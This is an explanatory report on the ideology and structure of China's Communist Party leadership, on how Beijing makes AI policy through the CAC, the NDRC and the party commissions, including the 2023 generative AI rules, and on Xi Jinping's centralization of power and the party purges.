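# The ideology of China's Communist Party leadership and its decisions about advanced AI

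## The Communist Party's leadership and its ideology

The Communist Party of China has governed the country since 1949 and permits no rival for power. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012, and he and a few dozen senior colleagues set national policy, including on artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars have long disagreed about what the party's leaders believe. Some regard them as pragmatists who keep whatever works, some as committed Marxists, and some as politicians whose first concern is to stay in power. The disagreement matters more as AI grows more capable, because these leaders decide what Chinese AI may do and which values it must express.

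### The circles of the party

The party's broadest layer is its general membership, which stood at 101.286 million at the end of 2025, about 7 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026), the yearly membership bulletin that the state news agency publishes for the party's personnel department. The party had just over 50 members when it was founded in 1921, according to Newsgd's *CPC membership tops 101 mln as Party marks 105th anniversary* (2026). People must apply and pass vetting to join, but most members hold no power. They include 26.1 million people who farm, herd or fish for a living, 22.1 million retirees and 2.5 million students.

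Only some 7.4 million party members, including junior clerks, work in party and government offices. Civil servants need not belong to the party, but Brødsgaard and Chen (2017), in *China's Civil Service Reform*, reported that 95 percent of those in leading posts at county level and above were members. The party also outranks the state. The two hierarchies run side by side down to the level of small towns, and at every level the party secretary ranks above the governor or mayor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* treats the idea of a Chinese state separate from the party as a fiction. The army also formally serves the party rather than the country.

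The party names a new Central Committee every five years. The current one began its term in 2022 with 205 full members and 171 alternates, according to Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum*. Almost every important central and provincial leader sits on it, along with senior officers and the heads of state-owned companies, and MacroPolo's *About The Committee* calls it the "selectorate" of Chinese politics. The few hundred people in the Central Committee or just below it are the party elite. Their outlook may differ a good deal from that of the 100 million ordinary members, so claims about each group need separate evidence.

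Within the Central Committee sits the Politburo. It had 24 members in 2022. It has since lost three to expulsion, the latest of them in July 2026, as Semafor's *Xi steps up corruption purge* (2026) reported, and in October it gained a general, Zhang Shengmin, which leaves 22. Seven of these make up the Politburo Standing Committee, the top decision-making body. Apart from Xi they are:

- Li Qiang, the premier, who runs the government
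- Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature
- Wang Huning, who heads the main advisory assembly and also manages policy on Taiwan and Hong Kong
- Cai Qi, who runs the party's central bureaucracy
- Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice premier
- Li Xi, who heads the party's discipline inspectors

Xi leads the party as general secretary. He also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and is state president, a post with few duties. He broke with custom by taking a third term as party leader in 2022. Observers widely expect him to take a fourth in late 2027, according to the Associated Press's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

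Formally, the party's larger bodies elect its smaller, more senior ones, but in practice authority runs mostly from the top down. The Diplomat's *How China's Party Congress Actually Works* (2022) explains that about 2,300 delegates to a party congress elect the Central Committee, whose members then elect the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary. When the Central Committee met in October 2026, it confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including 24 of its own full members, whose cases the Politburo had already decided, according to Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026). The Central Committee is a weak check on the leaders it elects because they can decide to remove its members. The party's constitution is also a weak check because, by design, it contains very few actual rules, as Asia Society's *Raising the Curtain on China's 20th Party Congress* points out.

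### Doctrine from Mao to Xi

Official doctrine starts from Marxism-Leninism, which combines a theory of history with a theory of organisation. Karl Marx held that material forces drive history, because the tools a society works with and who owns them shape its classes, its laws and even its ideas. He argued that the conflict between owners and workers under capitalism would end in revolution, leading first to socialism, with the means of production in common hands, and finally to communism, a society without classes. Vladimir Lenin, who led the Russian revolution of 1917, added that workers needed a single disciplined party to lead them, and that this party would rule after the revolution.

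The Leninist half of the party's doctrine has hardly changed. Anthony Saich, a contributor to Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025), dates the main features of the party's organisation to the late 1920s. Its core principle is democratic centralism, under which lower bodies obey higher ones and the individual yields to the collective. Saich describes the party's idea of representation as an extreme form of trusteeship, in which the party knows what is best for the people.

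The party has interpreted the Marxist half of its doctrine far more flexibly. Mao Zedong, who led the country from 1949 until his death in 1976, took it as a call to class struggle. He forced farmers into communes, and in the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 he mobilized young Red Guards to attack supposed class enemies and traditional culture. In its 2021 resolution on its history, the party conceded that the Cultural Revolution "brought disaster to the country and the people" (quoted in Hillman and Ji, *The Communist Party of China*, 2025).

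Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader from the late 1970s, brought in markets and private business without renouncing Marx. The party's theorists argued that communism requires a highly developed economy, and that China, being poor, was still in the "primary stage of socialism" and had to build up its industry before it could resume moving toward communism. Under the party constitution, this stage will last at least a century, and the communism that follows it is left undefined. Deng also revived one of Mao's slogans, "seek truth from facts", and used it to justify market reform. His successor Jiang Zemin also adapted the ideology, with the "three represents", a formula under which the party represents the most advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the majority of the people. In practice, this let private entrepreneurs join the party, which would have been inconceivable under Mao.

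Under Xi, the official doctrine is Xi Jinping Thought, which the party presents as the current form of Chinese Marxism. The doctrine's central promise is national rejuvenation, meaning China's return to wealth and great-power standing. The party now casts itself as the guardian of the traditional culture that the Red Guards attacked. Xi has also forbidden using either Mao's era or Deng's to discredit the other. The leadership still invokes communism. In the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), carried by Xinhua, it put the pursuit of "the high ideal of communism" first among the reasons for the party's success.

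Scholars disagree about how Marxist the party's ideology still is. In a chapter of Hillman and Ji's book, Yingjie Guo calls Marxism an "empty signifier". Hillman and Ji think that goes too far, because the party still relies on Marxism-Leninism to justify state direction of the economy and the suppression of dissent. Alice Miller, writing in the collection that Chiu and colleagues edited, sees Xi more as Deng's successor than as a second Mao, because his emphasis on economic development and party discipline goes back through Deng to a 1956 party congress. The party has reversed its positions on markets, capitalists and Confucius, but never its claim that it alone should rule.

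### Pragmatism and dogmatism

This history suggests that the party may be pragmatic about economics and dogmatic about power, but both terms need defining. Pragmatism is readiness to change a policy or belief when it fails to serve the holder's own goals. Dogmatism is holding a belief, whatever it is, so firmly that contrary evidence does not change it. Both words describe how a person holds a belief, which people often confuse with other things.

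One of these is the belief's content. Suppose a finance official sincerely thinks that free capital markets always outperform state banks. Every deregulation she backs ends in a crash, and each time she concludes that it did not go far enough. Her view is liberal, but she is a dogmatist. A censor who scraps a keyword filter because it annoys users and doesn't stop any dissent is illiberal but, on that point at least, a pragmatist.

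Whether officials sincerely believe the ideology is also a separate question from whether they learn from results. A county party secretary might privately find Xi Jinping Thought empty, recite it at every study session, and change his farm policy whenever the harvest is poor. A true believer in the next county might change hers just as quickly. Social scientists call the first secretary's recitations preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because one's true view is unsafe or unwelcome.

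How consistent a person's beliefs are is separate from how willing that person is to change them. A retired engineer may want both freer markets and a guaranteed state job for everyone, and refuse to give up either. A party theorist may have a highly consistent Marxist worldview and still substantially revise it after a bad decade. Confusing consistency with unwillingness to change is a serious problem in survey research, where inconsistent answers can be mistaken for open-mindedness.

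The definition of pragmatism takes a person's goals as given. A leader who cares only about preserving the party's rule could change economic policy repeatedly without reconsidering that goal, and would still count as pragmatic about means. Whether leaders would ever revise their goals is a separate and harder question. Pragmatism also depends on hearing about failure, and an official who is willing to change course may never learn that he has reason to. Daniel Koss, another contributor to Chiu and colleagues, credits the party with an unusual capacity to adapt but argues that it is weakening this capacity by purging its own history and the historians who record it. The party calls dwelling on its past mistakes "historical nihilism".

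These distinctions matter in practice largely because Chinese voters cannot replace their leaders. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, could affect schooling, policing, the courts and the economy at once. Party commissions and ministries write China's AI rules, but they answer to the innermost circles. If a few people decide how to build and use such systems, their beliefs may matter more than the opinions of the other 1.4 billion. Pragmatic leaders would presumably correct a system that was damaging their own aims, but dogmatic leaders might not, and their values could then become very hard to dislodge. The public would not necessarily do better, because ordinary citizens might be more dogmatic than their leaders, and finding out whether they are requires evidence.

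### Evidence on a closed leadership

The evidence is poor and in some respects getting worse. In the preface to the volume by Chiu and colleagues, Isaac Kardon describes archives that have closed, fewer meetings with Chinese scholars and officials, and less candour at those that still take place.

Speeches and published documents are plentiful, and they matter whether or not the speaker believes them, because officials across the country have to study them and act on them. They are much weaker evidence of what leaders privately believe. Xi's essay on Chinese civilisation, which a party journal printed in July 2022, summarised a talk he had given the Politburo that May, and outsiders cannot tell what the summary left out. Hillman and Ji show that the party also employs large numbers of wordsmiths to keep old phrases in use while their practical meaning changes, so a quotation from Marx may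 express a belief or merely keep up appearances. Communiqués routinely record unanimous agreement, which hides any earlier argument.

Internal documents should be franker than public ones because officials write them for other officials. One leaked communiqué equated historical nihilism with denying the party's legitimacy as China's long-term ruler, which plainly states what the leadership fears. But few such documents get out, the people who leak them choose which ones, and outsiders cannot always confirm that a text is genuine. Instructions to subordinates are also meant to persuade them.

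Leaders' careers are easier to verify than their beliefs. MacroPolo has assembled complete career data for all 376 people who joined the Central Committee as full or alternate members in 2022. Researchers can use such records to work out who served with whom and what experience the party rewards. But careers are weak evidence of beliefs, because the party's personnel department assigns the posts, and the rules that Brødsgaard and Chen describe require local leaders to move on after ten years in the same job. An official may have worked in a technology ministry only because a post there was vacant.

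Policies are perhaps the best evidence of what the party's leaders believe, because a government that gives up revenue or control to pursue an aim probably cares about that aim. But one policy can fit several motives. If Beijing loosened a rule on AI companies, it might be responding to evidence that the rule had failed, following the Marxist teaching that productive forces drive history, or seeking the growth that keeps the party secure. A decision helps distinguish these explanations only when they would have led to different choices, which is rare. Many people also shape each policy, and a compromise between two camps may match the beliefs of neither.

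Surveys ask people about their views directly, but they rarely reach the party's leaders. According to Xinhua's figures, nearly half of all party members are farmers, herders, fishers or retirees, and only about 7 percent work in party or government offices. Only about one in 270 random samples of 1,000 members would include someone from the Central Committee. Surveys of members can therefore show what kind of person the party admits, and perhaps how membership affects people's opinions, but they offer at most an indirect view of the elite. Members also have more reason than most citizens to give interviewers the answers the party wants, because they have careers to protect.

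## How AI policy is decided in Beijing

China's AI policies are good evidence of what its leaders believe only where those leaders made the decisions, and they rarely decide every part of a policy. Xi and the Standing Committee state their goals in a few general sentences. Regulators, ministries, professors and sometimes companies then help turn those goals into rules that companies must obey.

### From the Standing Committee to a binding rule

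Instructions on AI become more specific as they move down the hierarchy. In July 2026 the Politburo included one line on AI in its economic plans for the rest of the year, according to the Harbin broadcaster's *下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). The Politburo told officials to continue AI Plus, a national programme to spread AI through industry and services, and to improve AI governance. The State Council, China's cabinet, had given more detail a month earlier. According to Xinhua, it called for very large computing clusters, better training data and a tiered system of safety supervision. In December an official of the state planning agency named priorities for AI Plus, including mining and disaster response, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

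The party commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries. In each one, senior leaders direct one policy area on the party's behalf. Two of them matter most for AI. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party announced in March 2023, chooses national research missions and major projects and coordinates the national laboratories, according to Asia Society's *Technology* (2023). Ding Xuexiang chairs it. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission handles online censorship, propaganda and security, so it also handles much of what chatbots may tell people. Xi set it up in 2014 and chaired it for years. Cai Qi took over in the first half of 2023, according to three official sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*. In June 2026 Cai also became head of the party's central ideology school, Reuters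 reported.

Each commission has a government body as its office. The science ministry serves Ding's commission, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, serves Cai's. Most of this table comes from Matt Sheehan's map of the whole apparatus in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026).

| Body | What it does on AI | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | Sets direction and priorities; has the last word | Formally, the Central Committee |
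| Science and technology commission | Sets research strategy and picks major projects | The top party leadership |
| Cyberspace commission | Gives political direction on online content, data and security | The top party leadership |
| State Council | Issues national development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and AI Plus | In practice, the top party leadership |
| CAC | Drafts and enforces most binding AI rules | Cai Qi's commission; also the State Council |
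| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads AI Plus | The State Council, where Ding oversees it under Premier Li Qiang |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises on long-term strategy; funds research | Ding's commission; also the State Council |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and standards; co-signs CAC rules | The State Council, where Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees it |

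The bodies in the lower half of the table issue almost all the binding rules. Those above them approve and steer policy, but seldom deal with exactly what a company must do. Several agencies answer to both the party and the government, and the party has more power over them.

The first major rules on algorithms show that issues can travel up this hierarchy as well as down, so an order from the top may be one that an agency asked for. In 2017 the party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms were choosing what users read and the party feared losing control of the public agenda. In December 2020 a Central Committee document called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and the final version that December, co-signed by the industry ministry, the police ministry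 and the market regulator. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that the CAC had played a leading part in bringing its own concerns to the Central Committee in the first place.

The CAC also helps draft statutes. When the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, the cyberspace commission's office was one of two principal drafters, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

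Xi's own role is harder to establish. Sheehan argued in 2023 that Xi sets the direction of AI policy and leaves the detailed drafting to others. State media often credit Xi with directing a policy but had not done so for the AI regulations. The texts also lacked the uncompromising style of measures in which he was personally involved, such as his decision to cancel Ant Group's stock market listing after the founder of its affiliate Alibaba criticised the government. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and it is now more than three years old. Xi has since paid AI more public attention, and in July 2026 state media announced that he would give the keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Closer attention could bring closer control, but giving speeches about AI doesn't show that he is involved in drafting its regulations.

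### The NDRC's unannounced role

Before 2023 the NDRC had little to do with AI beyond building computing infrastructure. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed a gap between American and Chinese AI, which alarmed China's leaders and led them to favour development over control. Sheehan reports that, as part of this change, they apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

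China's leaders never announced that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would coordinate AI policy. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. Outsiders can, however, see the order in which agencies sign official documents. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has signed key AI regulations second, directly after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Signature order is one way Chinese officials measure an agency's influence, and it affects budgets and careers, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The order was the same in May 2026, when the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents. Trivium China, a policy research firm, described the opinions as the groundwork for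 China's first dedicated framework for AI agents. Two months later the NDRC led other departments in publishing a plan for international AI cooperation, according to Xinhua.

Choosing the NDRC was a decision about priorities, because the CAC's main job is to control online content, whereas the NDRC's is to promote economic growth. According to Singer and Sheehan, the NDRC also tried to make other agencies assess how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence, before issuing them. The leadership could put an agency with different incentives beside the CAC instead of telling the CAC to relax particular clauses.

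Official announcements don't reliably show who is in charge. In December 2023, nine months after announcing the science and technology commission, the party had not named its chair or any members, and Asia Society thought Xi might lead it. Asia Society's guide still listed Xi as head of the cyberspace commission, which Cai had reportedly been running for at least five months. Sheehan describes parts of his 2026 map as informed speculation, because rivalries between agencies and between individuals are very hard to see from outside. The map shows who has authority over an issue, but who won the argument about it usually remains unknown.

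### How experts reach the top

China's leaders hear from specialists through several channels. The science and technology commission has a secretive advisory committee of experts, which the party convened in 2019. Ministries have their own think tanks, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, has been especially influential on AI. Leaders also occasionally hear from foreign executives. In October 2026, Ding discussed the development and governance of AI with a group that included Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

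The most visible channel is the Politburo's collective study session. About every six weeks, usually after a full meeting, the Politburo hears a lecture on one subject from an outside expert, discusses it, and listens to a speech by Xi. The current Politburo had held 25 sessions by April 2026, according to the party newspaper's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*. Only one had AI as its stated subject, though the head of CAICT lectured on "future industries" in January 2026.

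The Politburo first studied AI on 31 October 2018, during its previous term, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. Xi then called AI an important driving force of a new technological and industrial revolution and said that developing it faster was a strategic question for China. The Beijing news site Qianlong reprinted these remarks in *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026). Xi also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase that officials have repeated since.

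The second session took place on 25 April 2025, three months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured. Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for AI that served industry, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

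Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer considered this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Helen Toner was more struck by the continuity. The published summary did not mention artificial general intelligence or large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Zheng's field was computer vision, an older branch of AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Xi had not named any specific danger. Later that year, two of the CAC's subordinate bodies published a framework of AI risks that included loss of human control, and a third version followed in September 2026.

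It is unknown how much the lecturers influenced Xi, because the party publishes only a summary of his speech and nothing of what the lecturers proposed. Xi also presumably arrives with a prepared speech. The wording of the speech is better evidence of experts' influence. Wagner and Zhou found mechanisms similar to Xi's warning and emergency systems in 2021 AI ethics guidelines written by an expert committee attached to the science ministry. Singer traced Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" to a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists. Experts' ideas therefore seem to reach top leaders, but they may take years and arrive through documents rather than a single lecture.

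Lower-level officials treat the sessions as instructions. After the 2025 session, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to put Xi's words into effect, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Zhejiang's party secretary pledged a new computing system and faster progress on AI Plus. The CAC and other ministries issued a plan to improve the public's digital skills, though they may well have been preparing it already. Such displays of agreement, known in Chinese as *biaotai*, require almost nothing of an official.

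Money and staff are better signs of a real response. By the 2018 session, provinces and cities were already competing to become AI hubs under the State Council's 2017 plan by offering research parks and subsidies. Liaoning, a province with much heavy industry, later responded to AI Plus by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. In July 2026 a district of Foshan, in the south, opened a government bureau solely for robots and other "embodied" AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *“人工智能局”相继挂牌，在下一盘什么棋？* (2026). Singer and Sheehan called AI Plus in its early form a "policy meme", meaning a slogan that helped officials across the country raise resources for their own projects.

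### The generative AI rules of 2023

China's regulation of generative AI is the best-documented case of others changing a leading agency's plans. On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published a draft in its own name. Seven agencies signed the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which came out in July, and several of its clauses were much easier to comply with than those in the draft.

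| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research | No exemption | Exempts developers and users who offer no service to the public |
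| Banned output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies must act promptly and retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Sets no fines of its own; relies on existing laws |

The change to the first two clauses mattered most. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, which nobody could check for truth, and the models sometimes invent facts. Every company would therefore have broken the law on its first day under the April wording, while the July wording required a company to show that it was trying to comply. The CAC kept its requirement that content reflect the party's core socialist values.

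Scholars pressed for the changes openly, holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed softer wording for particular provisions. Companies pressed more quietly, above all Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group of users a month before the draft came out. Singer and Sheehan found many of the experts' suggestions in the final text. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and a leading voice in the debate, used a favourite party turn of phrase in the title of an analysis of the new rules, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

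The scholars and Baidu probably had more influence over which clauses changed, and how, than over whether the CAC would soften the draft at all. The economy was weak and the leadership had already decided that China must catch up, so the leaders had their own reasons to want what the critics were asking for. The NDRC had also just joined the process as second signatory. If the critics had written the same articles in 2021, when the party was punishing technology companies, they might have achieved very little.

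The technology company Tencent appears to have influenced the name of China's 2022 deepfake regulation but little else in it. While officials were preparing the rules, Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis", and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted it in the title. The regulation still required companies to label synthetic content, register users under their real names and keep to the "correct political direction".

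Companies have one lasting advantage in that they understand the technology. When CAC officials first met AI companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff resorted to metaphors. A regulator with so little understanding has to rely on others to tell it what is feasible. The CAC has since learned a good deal by running a compulsory registry of algorithms and testing models before their release, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

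Scholars have had less success in pushing for a national AI law. In March 2024 seven experts, including Zhang and an engineer from CAICT, published a complete draft with detailed duties for developers, providers and users, according to Hipolito Calero, a former research intern at a Georgetown University think tank. The State Council had said the year before that it was preparing such a law, but Beijing then postponed it. The scholars' draft still has no legal force, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, and the CAC and other agencies continue to regulate one application at a time.

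### How far a small elite decides

Whether a small elite sets China's AI strategy depends partly on who counts as the elite. The seven men of the Standing Committee set direction and priorities. They can decide that China needs its own chips, that AI should serve industry, and that growth matters more than control this year. No agency will openly contradict Xi's stated wishes. But there is little sign that the seven wrote the clauses on training data. A larger elite, made up of the few hundred people in or just below the Central Committee, decides much more because it includes the ministers and regulators who sign the rules. Even this group excludes the professors who proposed new wording and the companies that lobbied for it.

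The leaders could have overruled any of these people, so they accepted the clauses they let stand, but that is weak evidence that they hold the beliefs behind them. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers from dangerous schedules. Sheehan traces these protections to academics and journalists who had documented the workers' conditions, though a reader might attribute them to Xi's socialism.

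Political scientists have long called this kind of government fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described it in the 1980s in their study of Chinese energy policy. Ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give each other orders, yet each controlled something the others needed, such as money, land or a permit. A large project went ahead only when they struck a bargain or a superior stepped in. Policy therefore changed slowly, and agencies often reshaped it while carrying it out. In 2009 Andrew Mertha extended the idea by showing how journalists, activists and officials on the margins had used these divisions to influence decisions about dams.

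Much of this still applies to AI. In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the economic use of data, and gave it some of the CAC's powers. Its first director came from the CAC, an appointment that Sheehan suspects was a compromise. A year later, foreign contacts told China that it would need an AI safety institute to have any chance of joining a new international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that agencies then competed to control it. The government eventually formed an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power that its members did not already have. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would have expected this sort of result, in which every important party is included and nobody is clearly in charge.

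The theory fits the top leadership less well. It described leaders who often had to build agreement among powerful ministries, but Xi has moved authority from the ministries to party commissions led by trusted colleagues. Asia Society judges that the 2023 reforms greatly weakened the State Council's role in science policy. When the leadership wanted a coordinator for AI, it seems to have simply appointed one. Agencies still bargain over AI, but mainly over how to carry out a decision and who will control the result.

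The already limited room for debate over AI policy could shrink further. Sheehan thought in 2023 that debate over AI rules was unusually open because the questions were technical and new, and because ministries and state companies had not yet had decades to build up interests to defend. Scholars have almost no freedom to argue about subjects the party considers sensitive, such as Taiwan. The more the leadership sees AI as a matter of national security, the more likely it is to restrict debate about AI policy in the same way.

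## Centralization, factions and purges under Xi Jinping

Xi can take a policy area from one agency and give it to another because he holds more power than any Chinese leader since Deng, and perhaps since Mao. When he took office in 2012, his colleagues expected him to share power. How he gathered it, and whom he has removed since, affect who can still tell him that a decision about AI is a mistake.

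### From shared leadership to one man

Mao's successors had seen the harm a party leader could do when nobody could overrule him, so they adopted several safeguards. The state constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Most of the other safeguards were customs. Members of the Standing Committee made major decisions together, and each ran a policy area with little interference from the rest. From 2002, leaders who had reached 68 retired at the next party congress. Future party leaders also served an apprenticeship on the Standing Committee. Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, served for ten years, and Xi served for five.

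These customs were fragile. The party had never limited the terms of its general secretary, whose post matters far more than the presidency. Deng had pushed out two general secretaries in the 1980s without holding the post himself. Shared leadership lasted because several powerful people, some of them retired, could together punish anyone who tried to dominate the rest.

By the end of Hu's second term the system was working badly. Nine men sat on the Standing Committee, disputes between them dragged on, and corruption had spread through the party and the army. Scholars disagree about how Xi then gained so much power. Some think senior figures agreed on the need for a stronger leader and deliberately gave Xi the authority to clean up the system. But many of those figures had profited from the old arrangement, and it is hard to see why they would have empowered someone to act against them.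 Others think Xi beat his rivals at a time when the retired leaders were losing influence. But he had no obvious following of his own in 2012, which makes it hard to explain why he won quickly and with little visible resistance.

Xi took charge of the party and the armed forces at the same time, whereas his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had waited almost two years for the military post. Xi created new party commissions on subjects such as economic reform and national security, and chaired the most important ones himself. This weakened the premier, who had traditionally run the economy, and let Xi instruct ministries directly, as the commissions now do on AI. In 2016 the party declared him its "core", a title that Hu never held.

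In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. The change mattered because officials who disliked Xi's policies could no longer expect to outlast him. It gave him little new authority, since the presidency has few duties.

The leadership named in 2022 completed the centralization of power under Xi. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67, a year before custom required, while Xi stayed at 69 and General Zhang Youxia kept his Politburo seat at 72, both past the customary retirement age. Three of the four newcomers to the Standing Committee had worked for Xi. Li Qiang had run his office in Zhejiang province, Ding Xuexiang had been his secretary in Shanghai, and Cai Qi had served in Fujian and Zhejiang while Xi was there. None of the other six members of the committee had an independent base from which to oppose Xi.

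### Rival camps, old and new

A faction in Chinese politics is a group of officials who share a patron, a career or a family background and help one another advance. The party forbids factions, so they publish no programmes and keep no lists of members. Observers of the Hu years usually described three:

- The Communist Youth League camp had risen through the party's youth organisation, as Hu had. It supposedly included Li Keqiang and Hu Chunhua, whom many people expected to lead the party one day.
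- Jiang Zemin's network had its roots in Shanghai, where he had been party secretary, and kept some influence after he retired.
- The "princelings" were the children of revolutionary leaders. Xi is one of them.

Specialists have never agreed on who belonged to which camp, or even on whether the Youth League camp existed. Wang Huning has advised Jiang, Hu and Xi in turn. The princelings shared a background but often competed with each other. Bo Xilai, the party secretary of Chongqing and the son of a revolutionary, was campaigning for a seat on the Standing Committee when he was removed from office in 2012, and is now serving a life sentence for corruption.

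Another account of the Hu years groups leaders by their policy goals rather than their personal ties. Reformers favoured markets, foreign business and perhaps some limited political change, while conservatives favoured public ownership and strict party control. According to this account, conservatives used Hu's slogan, the "scientific outlook on development", to displace Jiang's three represents. Reformers responded with talk of a "harmonious society", which repackaged Jiang's ideas in terms his critics might accept. The conservatives were stronger by the 2007 party congress and the reformers recovered in 2012, but the conservatives won for good around 2015 and gathered behind Xi.

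This would explain why Xi's early policies conflicted with each other. In 2013 the party promised to give the market a "decisive" role in the economy and also to strengthen state companies. If the account is right, Xi's policies depend on a coalition that could outlast him. But the evidence for it is mostly changes in the wording of party documents, and a politician may attack a slogan only to weaken the rival who coined it. The documents also cannot show whether Xi was a conservative all along or joined the side that was winning.

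Those older contests are largely over. Jiang died in 2022 and Li Keqiang in 2023, and Hu Chunhua lost his Politburo seat. Any remaining factions are probably among Xi's own followers, whom observers often sort into Fujian, Zhejiang and Shanghai groups according to where they met him. If these groups do compete, AI is one area where they would do so, because Cai, Ding and Li Qiang each oversee part of it. Outsiders have little evidence beyond rumour about whether the three men have clashed over it.

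Officials from the aerospace and arms industries form another group. Three of them joined the Politburo in 2022: Ma Xingrui, who had managed the main state space contractor; Yuan Jiajun, who had helped lead the crewed spacecraft programme; and Zhang Guoqing, now a vice premier, who had run the arms maker Norinco. None of the three had worked under Xi in the provinces. Xi may have promoted them because they had built complicated technology without foreign help, which is what he wants for chips and AI. He may also have valued them because they had spent their careers outside the provincial networks and so owed their rise to him.

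### How much a career reveals

Researchers identify factions mainly from officials' biographies. They record where officials were born and studied, who their relatives are and, above all, whom they worked with, and they treat an overlap as a sign of loyalty. The method is easy to apply and replicate. But two people who worked together may have detested each other, and most senior officials have enough connections to fit several factions.

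Xi spent 17 years in Fujian and more than four in Zhejiang, where thousands of other officials were working at the time. A researcher who searches the careers of people Xi promoted will therefore usually find a connection to him. To show that the connection mattered, the researcher would also have to count the officials who had the same connection but were not promoted.

The recent purges cast doubt on this method. In 2022 few officers seemed closer to Xi than Zhang Youxia, whose father had fought alongside Xi's father. Observers also counted two other members of the military commission, He Weidong and Miao Hua, as Xi's men because they had risen through army units based in Fujian. The party has since expelled all three. Either their ties to Xi were never what they seemed or the ties did not protect them, and either way their biographies were a poor guide to what Xi would do.

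Predictions about the general who replaced them were little better. After Zhang Shengmin became a vice-chair of the military commission in October 2025, analysts quoted in Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* disagreed about whom he was loyal to. Some called him Xi's enforcer because he ran the army's anti-corruption investigations. Others pointed to his long service in the Rocket Force, China's missile force, which would have brought him into contact with Zhang Youxia, a former head of military procurement. One thought it unclear whether Xi or Zhang Youxia had the upper hand in the army, but within a year Zhang Youxia was out of the party.

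Rumours spread when there is little official information about China's leaders. In October 2026 Hu Chunhua was missing from his expected seat at a commemoration, and rumours said he had disappeared. 黃 (2026), in *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式*, reported that he then appeared in television footage of the Central Committee's closing session. Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, kept his freedom when two of his bosses fell, Bo Xilai in 2012 and Sun Zhengcai in 2017. According to Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, he came under investigation only in October 2026, 14 years later than his connections would have suggested.

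### The purges and the plenum of October 2026

Xi began his campaign against corruption as soon as he took office. By October 2026 the party's inspectors had punished 7.9 million people, more than 960 of them senior officials, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026). The early targets included people who had been powerful before Xi took office, such as Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Standing Committee who had controlled the police. The recent targets are mostly people who rose under Xi.

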